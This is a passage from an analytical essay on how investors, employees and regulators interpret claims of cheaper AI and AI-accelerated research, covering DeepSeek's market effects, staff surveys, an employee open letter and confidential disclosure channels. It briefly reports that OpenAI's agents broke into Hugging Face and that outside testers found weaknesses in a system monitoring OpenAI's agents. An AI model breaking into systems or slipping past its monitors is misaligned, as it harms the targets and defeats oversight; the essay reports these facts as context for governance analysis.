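In *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, Zhao (2025) tested whether the pattern held beyond the best-known companies. The event study measured abnormal returns (the part of each share's return that general market movements do not explain) from 21 to 28 January. US firms that had discussed generative AI on earnings calls in the previous two years did about 1.2% better than firms that had not. The gain was larger for firms short of money, which is consistent with investors expecting cheaper AI to help them. AI providers and their hardware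 suppliers lost 4.6% on average.

Zhao estimates that the 733 AI-exposed firms gained about $200 billion, roughly a third of what Nvidia lost in a day. The paper is preliminary, and it counts a firm as exposed if the firm mentioned generative AI even once. But the gains did not reverse over the following month, and the same test showed no effect in the days before the release.

AI news does not usually hurt the shares most exposed to AI. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 model releases, including DeepSeek's, and found that the most exposed US shares outperformed the least exposed in the days around those releases. Most releases show that AI can do more, but DeepSeek's also suggested that AI might need fewer chips.

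### Two readings of a tenfold fall in cost

Whether cheaper AI is bad for Nvidia depends on how much more of it people buy. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is constant at e and the price of AI work falls to a tenth of what it was, people buy 10^e times as much, so total spending changes by a factor of 10^(e − 1).

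| Elasticity | Amount of AI work | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 0.63 times |
| 1 | 10 times | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | 15.8 times | 1.58 times |

Pessimists think the elasticity of demand for computing is below 1, so the world will need fewer chips, while optimists think it is above 1 and expect spending to grow. The optimists call this the Jevons paradox, after the economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal.

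A firm that buys AI gains from lower prices whether demand for chips rises or falls. If it was paying 10 for AI, it now pays 1 for the same work, and it buys more only if the extra work is worth the money. This explains why investors could bid up software companies' shares without settling the argument about chips.

Nvidia's 17% fall doesn't show what investors believed, because more than one set of beliefs could explain it. If Nvidia's value is proportional to total spending on AI, the drop would be right if investors were certain that costs had fallen tenfold and thought the elasticity of demand was 0.92. It would also be right if they thought the elasticity was 0.8 but saw only a 46% chance that the claim was true.

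### Did the recovery prove the optimists right?

Prices recovered quickly. Nvidia regained some of its loss the next day, and Sherwood News reports that the Nasdaq 100 erased its fall within days. By that Thursday, Constellation and Vistra were again the S&P 500's best performers of the month (Sherwood News' *Despite DeepSeek, the AI energy trade is alive and well* (2025)). Nvidia recovered about 90% of its loss within a month, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA stocks have almost fully recovered, 1 month after DeepSeek panic sales*. US trade restrictions then helped push its shares to about $94 in April, well below their price after the DeepSeek selloff, but they closed at a record $154.31 in June (Quartz's *Nvidia stock hits a record*).

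Spending rose too. Taboga reports that Nvidia took in $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier, and calls this the Jevons paradox in practice. Insurance Journal (2026) concluded after a year that the idea of much easier and cheaper AI was "largely a mirage so far".

The growth in revenue might show that demand is elastic, but only if AI did become much cheaper. If it didn't, nobody has tested the elasticity.

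Even if the cost did fall tenfold, Nvidia's revenue growth is consistent with an elasticity either above or below 1. Its quarterly revenue rose by a factor of 1.86. With an elasticity of 1.2, the fall in cost would account for a factor of 1.58, and other causes would need to add only 18%. With an elasticity of 0.8, the fall in cost would have cut spending to 63% of its old level, and other causes would have had to almost triple it from there. Better models, AI agents that work for hours and easy funding for data centres could plausibly have caused that increase.

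Token counts do not help much in estimating elasticity either. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to different models, weekly usage grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. If a tenfold price cut explained all the growth, the elasticity would be about 2, but the models also improved, and reasoning models use more tokens per task.

A better test would compare similar customers whose prices fell by different amounts, because any one customer may spend more or less when AI gets cheaper. The start-up Lindy, for instance, reportedly saved several million dollars by moving all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek.

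### A cheaper training run is not a research speedup

DeepSeek's figure was the cost of one training run. The company credited its savings to better algorithms, software and use of hardware, and did not claim that AI had made its research faster.

Cheaper training can speed up research, but by less than the saving suggests. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, and researchers spend four of them waiting for training runs. If the runs are ten times faster, the project takes 6.4 weeks, making it about 1.6 times as fast. AI could also double the speed of research while using so much computing power that each discovery costs more than before.

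What carries over to speedup claims is that a reader's gain or loss depends on what she owns.

| What the investor owns | If AI becomes cheaper to train and run | If AI speeds up research |
|---|---|---|
| A chipmaker | Gains if demand is elastic | Gains if AI researchers use more chips than their discoveries save |
| A rival developer | Gains if it can copy the method, loses if it must cut prices | Gains if it can copy the method, loses if it falls behind |
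| A firm that uses AI | Gains, unless customers can now replace its product | Gains from better models, with the same exception |

Rival developers responded to DeepSeek. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025), in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1*, report that OpenAI cut its prices twice within days and released its o3-mini model on 31 January, which they describe as a response. But OpenAI had already announced o3-mini in December, so the price cuts are better evidence of a reaction. Like DeepSeek, OpenAI later released an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

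The effect on developers was mixed. On OpenRouter, closed models from four leading US developers fell from 64% of traffic in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026, but their usage grew nearly fortyfold. An investor who looked only at market share would have missed most of the change in the developers' sales.

### What moved shares in 2026

Later DeepSeek models had much less effect. Vietnam Star, reposting a CNBC report, counts seven updates in the eleven months after R1, none of which moved markets comparably. But after another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the main US indices fell by almost exactly as much as they had after R1, according to Taboga, although individual shares behaved very differently.

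| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Zhipu AI | Not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |

Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the best models, but it was not especially cheap. Its price per token was about half that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used so many tokens that running a standard set of tests cost only 29% less. Taboga therefore interprets the release as adding another good supplier at existing prices. The shares that fell most were those of Zhipu AI and MiniMax, Chinese developers that sold similar models and had few other businesses. Alibaba and Xiaomi also build AI models but have many other sources of income.

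This reading fits the pattern of losses, but Taboga warns against attributing them to the release. Companies were reporting earnings that week, chip shares were already falling, and fighting between the United States and Iran had resumed. The almost identical index figures are probably a coincidence.

Software shares show that a company's position can also change over time. In January 2025, investors expected Salesforce to gain from cheaper AI. Over the following year, fear that AI would replace conventional software, which traders called the "SaaSpocalypse", hurt its shares. Axios' *Software gets relief as AI trade recalibrates* (2026) reported that Salesforce rose 4% in February 2026 after its results calmed that fear. Nvidia fell more than 5% the same day despite excellent results. Both moves followed earnings reports, not a new model, so they show what investors worried about more than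 how they react to a claim.

An example with invented numbers shows how cheaper AI can hurt a firm that uses it. A software company earns 100 from its customers and pays 20 for AI, leaving 80. If AI becomes ten times cheaper, the company keeps 98. But if a fifth of its customers use the cheap AI to build their own tools instead, its revenue falls to 80 and its AI bill to 1.6, leaving 78.4, slightly less than before the price fell.

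There is not yet a clear case of this kind involving a claim about self-improving AI, because too many other factors affected Anthropic's valuation around the time of its offering.

### How governments read the same news

Officials cared more about what DeepSeek's methods meant for US export controls, which limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, than about whether they would reduce chip sales. Critics of the controls thought a Chinese model near the frontier showed that they had failed. Defenders replied that DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips that were still legal to export when Nvidia sold them, and that the United States had since banned. They could also cite DeepSeek's chief executive, who said that money had never been the company's problem and "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

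The two sides were partly judging the controls by different goals. Suppose American developers have 100 units of computing power and Chinese developers have 10, and a published method makes every unit ten times as productive. The Chinese developers can now do what previously took the Americans all 100 units, so controls meant to keep that capability out of China have failed. But the Americans can use the method too, which gives them the equivalent of 1,000 units to China's 100, so controls meant to preserve a lead still work.

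Amodei defended the controls on the second ground. According to Understanding AI, he called 2026 and 2027 the critical window because he expected models to start surpassing people at everything then, "including AI design". If AI speeds up AI research, even a short lead could become valuable.

Other governments focused on who controlled the model. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government followed with a similar restriction in July. A US bill to keep such models out of federal agencies had not passed by August 2026. By July 2026, Nvidia, which had lost the most from DeepSeek's news, was defending access to models like DeepSeek's. That month, it and most American AI developers signed an open letter that stressed the drawbacks of blanket bans, including the loss of cheap models and weaker competition.

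Efficiency also weakens rules that depend on computing power. A regulator relying only on the European Union's or California's threshold would have overlooked V3, the model behind the largest one-day loss in stock-market history. The formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* put V3's training at about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the amount at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk and about 3% of the threshold in California's SB 53.

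## How do employees and recruits read a claim that AI does the research?

Investors could only guess what DeepSeek's savings meant for the companies they owned. A developer's own staff can compare a speedup claim with what they saw at work that week. They also have more at stake than most investors, because the claim affects their shares, their jobs and perhaps their safety. An engineer at Anthropic who read that Claude leads 26% of the company's research could have taken it in any of these ways:

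| What the claim may mean to staff | Who is most likely to care | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| The best tools and results are here | Researchers who want to work at the frontier | Join or stay |
| Your shares will gain value | Staff whose shares have not vested | Stay at least until they vest |
| The company will need fewer of you | Junior engineers, people who mostly write code | Specialise, retrain, leave |
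| The work may be dangerous | Safety researchers, and anyone who expects AI to improve itself soon | Press for change, resign, warn the public |

### Tools, shares and jobs

Programmers value good AI tools. The developers who refused to join METR's second trial turned down $50 an hour to avoid working without AI. Anthropic (2025) studied its own staff and found that many engineers were excited to take on work outside their speciality.

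There is less evidence that such tools attract recruits. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. But these people joined before most of the speedup claims, and they may have stayed for Anthropic's culture or its shares.

Developers also use money to compete for researchers. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta's technology chief said that only a few senior people received offers that large. Anthropic's valuation rose about eightfold between September 2025 and November 2026, so shares initially worth $1 million would have grown to about $8 million, ignoring dilution from newly issued shares. A claim that raises the share price gives staff a reason to stay until their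 shares vest, but it may also make them rich enough to leave afterwards.

Such high pay can be consistent with AI taking over the research, because a speedup alone doesn't determine how many people a firm employs. If research goes 1.6 times as fast with AI, 100 researchers can do the work of 160. A firm that had 100 researchers would then need only 63 to do the same amount of research as before, but 125 to do twice as much.

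According to thezvi, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee over the previous year. A year earlier, it had planned to triple its workforce outside the United States and quintuple the team that helps customers use its models. The company was growing, but its headcount includes sales and support staff, so a recruit worried about her prospects would need separate figures for researchers, broken down by seniority.

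In Anthropic's interviews, one employee described coming to work each day "to put myself out of a job". Another was optimistic in the short term but expected AI to eventually make many people irrelevant. A senior engineer said he would worry more about his skills if he were earlier in his career. Another noticed that junior colleagues asked her fewer questions because they asked Claude instead.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

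On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a joint statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not yet ask any company to slow down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers warned that AI could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control" it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

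A copy of the list made that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison later gave a total of 1,324. If Anthropic had nearly as many employees in July as in September, about one in ten of them signed.

Company leaders also signed, including Amodei, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI also said as a company that the world might at some point need to pace AI. Most signers therefore risked little, yet 267 of them, almost a quarter, withheld their names.

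The letter is weak evidence about the size of any speedup, because people with different views could sign it. In the comments that akrolsmir copied, Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, called the recent pace "a shock". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI asked for more public information about the pace of progress, arguing that voters cannot make decisions about it without the facts.

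The signers were reacting to more than speedup claims. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an attack Altman said he felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, signed the letter and resigned six weeks later, on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

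Coxon explained the race differently for each company. He thought many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first (Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*). He argued that a private company should not take this gamble. He was hopeful about agreements between American developers, but thought avoiding a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

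The researcher was concerned that growing pressure would lead companies to cut corners, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He did not accuse either company of faking its safety work, and he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor.

Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. Giving up that money is good evidence that he meant what he said, though not that he was right. It also weakens the charge that his warning was advertising. Coxon claimed that executives sound calmer in public than in private (Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*).

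Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. So a low resignation rate does not show that staff are calm. Coxon objected to the goal of self-improving AI, not to any measure of progress towards it. Anthropic published the 26% figure nine days after he left, so he was not reacting to it.

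### How much faster do staff think they work?

Companies often turn their employees' experience into a speedup claim by surveying them. Anthropic has published several such results:

| Survey | Who answered | Average speed or output with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Study of work at Anthropic, August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 system card, February 2026 | 16 employees | 2.5 times |
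| Claude Mythos Preview system card, spring 2026 | Technical staff, number not stated | About 4 times |

The August 2025 study is the most detailed. Anthropic also interviewed 53 of the respondents and analysed 200,000 records of their work with Claude Code. Staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that their productivity gain had risen from 20% to 50%. But more than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work. Staff also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it.

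Small samples make the averages unstable. According to a comment on Redwood Research's post, answers in the Opus 4.6 survey ranged from a 30% gain to a 700% gain. If only one person gave the top answer, excluding it would lower the average from 2.5 times to about 2.2 times.

People who are enthusiastic about AI may also be more likely to answer a survey about it. Anthropic messaged 207 employees directly for its 2025 study, and 64 replied. If those 64 gained 50% on average and the other 143 gained 20%, the average for everyone it messaged would be 29%. The remaining 68 respondents answered posts in the company's internal channels, so nobody knows how many people ignored them. Anthropic also warns that the survey was not anonymous, which may have encouraged staff to praise their employer's product, and that people may misremember how they worked a year earlier.

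Even an honest, anonymous respondent can be wrong. The developers in METR's first trial took longer with AI but believed it had made them faster, as Dubach notes in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*.

The wording of the survey question matters too. Suppose a researcher does in one week what would have taken her four weeks without AI. She could reasonably report a speedup of 4. But if two and a half of those four weeks would have gone on tasks worth only a tenth of the effort, AI has helped her do 1.75 weeks' worth of valuable work. METR suspects that people often think about speed when a survey asks about value.

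A Redwood Research writer would instead ask how many times faster everyone at the company would have to work without AI to be as productive as they are with it. The writer guessed 1.55, compared with the 4 from Anthropic's survey, and thought well-informed Anthropic employees would give an answer closer to 1.5 than to 4. The writer had low confidence in that guess, but it suggests that a survey average can be far from what the same staff might say after thinking about the question.

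It helps to follow up on what staff report. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic says staff initially reported that the model had made major research contributions on its own. When the company checked, the contributions were real but smaller than first thought, or different in kind, and in some cases the model had carried out a person's plan. Because Anthropic checked only the positive reports, it could have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

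### When can staff keep a company honest?

Employees can expose a false figure, and the more of them who know it is false, the more likely it is that one will. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.1% chance of speaking out, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one speaks out is then over 99% if all 5,300 Anthropic employees know, but about 2% if only 20 do.

Employees can check claims about everyday work better than claims about a company's overall pace. An engineer can tell whether AI writes most of her team's code, but few engineers can tell whether progress across the company has doubled, because that depends on unreleased models, comparisons with earlier years and forecasts. Recruits without friends at the company are in a weaker position, closer to that of investors.

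Shares and confidentiality agreements make people less likely to speak out. If they reduced each person's chance of doing so from 0.1% to 0.01%, the chance that at least one of the 5,300 would speak out would fall to 41%. An employee waiting to sell shares has little reason to dispute an exaggerated speedup, but more reason to object if the company seems to be understating its progress.

Employees who plan to give their money away still have a stake in the share price, because a higher valuation means more for their charities. At Anthropic, these employees also have some formal power to challenge management. Special Class E shares give employees votes on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi.

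OpenAI once used equity to discourage criticism more directly. In May 2024, Vox reported that the company had told departing staff they could lose their vested equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise it. OpenAI then dropped the practice. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, published a letter against such agreements. They wrote, as quoted in The Hill, that the agreements prevented them from raising concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked AI companies to allow criticism about risks and, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, called for protection from retaliation.

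### Whom can an employee tell?

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish them, or use a contract to silence them, for reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported a problem monthly updates.

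A pretraining researcher like Coxon would probably fall outside this definition, and SB 53 doesn't protect posts on social media anyway. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but only if they report a suspected violation of the law.

SB 53 is also more useful against hidden danger than against hype. A safety researcher who believes her company is concealing a dangerous acceleration may be able to report it. If she thinks the company is exaggerating, she will usually have no danger to report, but she may still be able to go to the SEC if the exaggeration misleads investors. SEC rules forbid using confidentiality agreements to stop such reports, and a successful tip can earn 10% to 30% of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million. That reward gives staff a reason to correct exaggerated claims, which partly offsets the incentive from their shares.

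The European Union has broader protection. Since August 2026, its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects job applicants and former staff as well as current employees. It can also protect people who go public, for example when they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act appears to have no whistleblower section, so employees there would have to rely on the state's general labour law.

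SB 53 exempts reports to California's attorney general from public records requests, so the public does not learn of them immediately. From 2027, the attorney general must produce an anonymized yearly summary of the reports.

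## Can a firm tell the regulator without telling everyone?

California also keeps some of the developers' own reports from the public. Under SB 53, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the public cannot request them. Confidential reporting like this lets a developer give officials a speedup figure without showing it to rivals and investors. That helps if the developer was hiding the figure for fear of rivals, but it makes the figure less reliable if the developer was honest only because investors would read it too.

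### What a private channel changes

The next example uses invented numbers. A developer is happy for the regulator to know the truth but badly wants to hide a high speedup from rivals. As before, each number is what the developer gains if an audience believes the truth instead of the opposite.

| | Regulator | Rivals | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| High speedup | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| Low speedup | 3 | 4 | 7 |

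In public, a high-speedup developer would claim a low speedup, because doing so would save it 5 with rivals and lose it only 2 with the regulator. A public claim of a low speedup is therefore uninformative. In private with the regulator, neither a high-speedup nor a low-speedup developer has a reason to lie, so a private channel solves the problem, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion.

Under mutual discipline, however, regulators learn less from a confidential statement than from a public one. In the earlier example, a high-speedup developer could save 4 by convincing regulators that its speedup was low, but it told the truth in public because it would have lost 6 with investors by lying. If it reports to regulators privately, investors never hear the lie, so the developer can lie without losing the 6. Regulators who understand this will ignore the report.

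The risk of exposure can keep a developer honest in place of investors. If a private lie is exposed with probability q and the developer then loses F, the developer stays honest as long as qF is at least 4. With a 5% chance of exposure, F has to be at least 80. If an inspector raises that chance to 40%, F only has to be at least 10.

Privacy also helps a firm that can prove its figure. In the three-firm example, the firm worth 90 stayed silent because proof would have attracted a rival. If it can show the proof to investors alone, it sells for 90, and the usual unraveling resumes. But privacy can't remove burdens that the regulator imposes. A developer above the regulator's threshold loses just as much by revealing its figure privately, so it will report only if the law requires it to.

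### A public band and a private figure

A developer can also combine the two, with a rough statement in public and an exact one in private. Goltsman and Pavlov show that this can convey more than either channel alone. In one of their examples, the truth is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Suppose the regulator responds to a speedup exactly as the developer would like, while rivals respond more strongly than it would like by 0.25. The developer's loss is the sum of the squared distances between each audience's response and the truth.

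| What the developer says | Average loss |
|---|---|
| The exact figure to the regulator, nothing to rivals | 0.146 |
| To everyone, whether the figure is above or below 0.75 | 0.135 |
| To everyone, whether it is above or below 0.73, and if above, the exact figure to the regulator | 0.129 |

In the third arrangement, the regulator gets no exact figure when the speedup is low, even though it and the developer want the same thing. If the regulator always got the exact figure, the public statement would give new information only to rivals, whose bias is too large for them to believe it. Withholding the figure discourages a high-speedup developer from saying "low" to calm its rivals, because that would also leave the regulator badly informed, which the developer doesn't want.

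Anthropic's policy has a similar structure. The company states publicly whether it has crossed its research threshold and, once it has, must show an external reviewer most of what it redacts. Anthropic presumably didn't design the policy with cheap talk in mind. The gain in the example is also small, since the loss is only about 4% lower than with public talk alone.

Goltsman and Pavlov also consider a neutral go-between who hears the truth from the speaker in confidence and advises each audience. If both audiences are biased in the same direction, it is best for the go-between to send each one a separate, deliberately imprecise message. The imprecision makes the audience's response to a small lie less predictable, so the speaker has less to gain from lying.

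### What each channel carries

Developers already use several private channels. Two lead to governments, one to outside evaluators, and two to the people who oversee or buy shares.

| Channel | Who reads it, and when | What stays secret | Does it cover research acceleration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 summaries of internal-use risk | California's emergency office, every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | The whole summary | Only if the developer links it to a catastrophic risk |
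| EU model reports | The European Commission's AI Office, around release, then at least every six months for the most capable models | Everything outside the public summary, if there is one | The model's ability to automate AI research, but not the firm's own pace |
| METR's place inside Anthropic | Six METR employees, continuously | Narrow categories of information | Yes |
| Draft S-1 | SEC staff, before the public filing | The draft, until the public filing | If the company treats it as important to investors |
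| Early investor meetings | Large investors, before the offering | The conversation | If the company raises it |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets only officials with a specific need to know see developers' summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and exempts the summaries from the state's public records law. Because the law defines catastrophic risk by outcomes, a developer whose research had doubled in speed could leave that out of its summary if its own assessment found no added risk of a disaster. A developer that makes fewer assessments also has less to report, because the summary covers only the assessments it has made.

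Under the law, the emergency office must review reports of safety incidents, may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and from 2027 must publish an anonymized annual digest of them. None of these provisions mentions the internal-use summaries, so news of an acceleration could reach the office in Sacramento and legally go no further.

Legislators originally planned to require more public disclosure. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), from the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes made to the bill after objections. One replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries, and another dropped the independent audits that would have started in 2030.

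New York's RAISE Act puts its oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks. Illinois's law, SB 315, includes audits. If the auditor checks whether a developer has followed its published framework, the audit will cover research acceleration only where the framework does.

In Europe, the main document is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Signatories report to the AI Office on each model that poses systemic risk, and publish a summary only if it would help people assess or reduce the risk. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities signatories should consider. But the AI Act mostly regulates models on the European market, and the strongest evidence of Anthropic's acceleration came from models it had not released.

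The Commission has much stronger powers than California's emergency office. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a developer to reduce a risk. Testing shows what a model can do, but a firm's pace depends on its history and how its staff use the model, so the Commission would need internal records to assess that pace.

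### Evaluators inside the company

After Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring outside evaluators into their companies. The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and has run a joint business group with it since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

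Since October, six METR employees have had laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. By contrast, evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need permission to publish.

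Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. The architecture could matter for a speedup estimate, because if a new one made models improve faster, METR would find it harder to tell whether the improvement came from AI, a good human idea or both.

METR's right to publish matters more than the laptops. An official who receives a misleading summary under SB 53 has no clear way to tell investors, but METR could read both versions of Anthropic's August risk report and tell everyone that the public one understated the acceleration. Allowing a private reader to contradict the public statement restores some of the discipline that private channels remove. An earlier review worked the same way. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the evaluators read five passages missing from Anthropic's public February report,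 along with a draft of the company's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR then expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines they had discussed.

An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may still hold back. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from a pilot with several developers, the evaluators admit that the need for good working relationships affected their judgment. They set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and sometimes chose not to make an unflattering claim. They also offered companies a "silent exit option", which let them leave the study without anyone knowing. In the unraveling result, silence counts against a firm because readers notice it, but readers wouldn't notice a company that left this way.

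Outside access at OpenAI has been narrower so far. METR's *Updates* describes a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They found several, but the exercise did not examine the pace of research.

### What investors hear in private

Disclosure meant for investors can also go to the regulator privately first. SEC staff had 147 days to question Anthropic about its draft S-1, from its confidential submission on 1 June to the public filing on 26 October (Ruwitch, *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records*, 2026). Saini and Wang note in *Anthropic moves toward IPO, stepping up race with OpenAI* (2026) that confidential submission protects sensitive financial details from rivals as well as the public.

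The protection is temporary. A company must publish its drafts at least 15 days before it starts formally marketing the shares. The SEC also releases its staff's questions and the company's answers, but no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, which for Anthropic means mid-December at the earliest. The exchange could show whether Anthropic rewrote its warning about acceleration because the SEC asked or because its own view had changed.

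Anthropic also tested the waters with large investors. According to RTTNews' *Anthropic Holds Early Investor Meetings Ahead Of Potential IPO* (2026), Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, discussed Claude, its coding assistant, business customers, management and the company's record of developing products. He gave no specific financial results or target valuation. A question about product development could easily have led to one about how much AI was speeding up research, but nobody has published what was said.

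Regulators that receive confidential disclosures don't necessarily share them with each other. The SEC protects investors, while California's emergency office deals with disasters. If Anthropic described its AI speedup differently to each, SB 53 would not expressly authorize the emergency office to send the SEC the summary it received. If both documents were public, anyone who read them could notice the difference.

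### How secrets get out

Each new recipient of confidential information gives attackers another place to steal it from. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes automatic alerts that METR escalates if they are unresolved after 12 hours, regular checks on who has access, and a security audit at least once a year. Even so, METR reported two incidents in August. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

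Some people who receive private news have their own reasons to keep it secret. Eliaz and Forges (2012), in *Disclosing Information to Interacting Agents*, study an official who can privately prove what she knows about a market to either of two firms, or to both. Suppose the price will be either 12 or 24, with equal probability, minus the firms' total output, and the official wants to maximize their combined profit. That profit averages 72 if she tells neither firm, 80 if she tells both and 81 if she tells only one. The firm she tells earns 45 on average, but would earn only 40 if it passed the news on. A large investor with advance news of a speedup is in a similar position, because the news is worth less once everyone has it. An official or evaluator who receives the same news doesn't profit from silence in this way, so only rules and professional pride keep them from passing it on.

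Requests for documents are a smaller risk. California's exemption fully covers the internal-use summaries. The European Commission can withhold requested documents to protect commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A developer might reasonably worry about how a court would apply that test to evidence that AI was beginning to build itself.

The regulator can also reveal a confidential speedup by acting on it. Suppose a speedup is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, every developer reports it in confidence, and the regulator visibly restricts those at 60 or more. Outsiders can then infer that restricted developers average 80 and unrestricted ones 30, so rivals learn most of what each developer was hiding. If the regulator also restricted a randomly chosen fifth of the developers below 60, the average for restricted developers would fall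 to about 68. That would be unfair to the extra developers, so a regulator would do better to inspect everyone all the time, since outsiders could then infer nothing about a particular developer from its being inspected.

### What bank supervision achieved

Banks already share information with regulators that they don't share with the public. In the United States, examiners rate each bank from 1 to 5 on matters such as its capital, management and access to cash. The bank learns its rating but may not publish it. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors that regulators place permanently in the largest banks.

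The secrecy is imperfect. In *The Information Content of Bank Examinations*, Berger and Davies (1998) studied how share prices moved around changes in these ratings. They concluded that downgrades revealed bad news that investors had not known, and that investors may have learned it when banks corrected their accounts. A regulator's private knowledge also becomes outdated. In *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance*, Berger, Davies and Flannery (2000) found that supervisors were worse overall than share and bond markets at predicting how a bank would do, although possibly better soon after an inspection. A quarterly summary of AI research might become outdated even faster.

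Silicon Valley Bank is the best-known failure of the system. Regulators closed it in March 2023, a day after customers withdrew $42 billion. The Federal Reserve's review the following month revealed that the bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. Shareholders and depositors had seen none of them. Publishing the warnings might not have saved the bank, because it could have started the run sooner, and the bank's public accounts had already shown large losses on its bonds. But the case shows that officials can know about a problem, keep it confidential and still fail to fix it.

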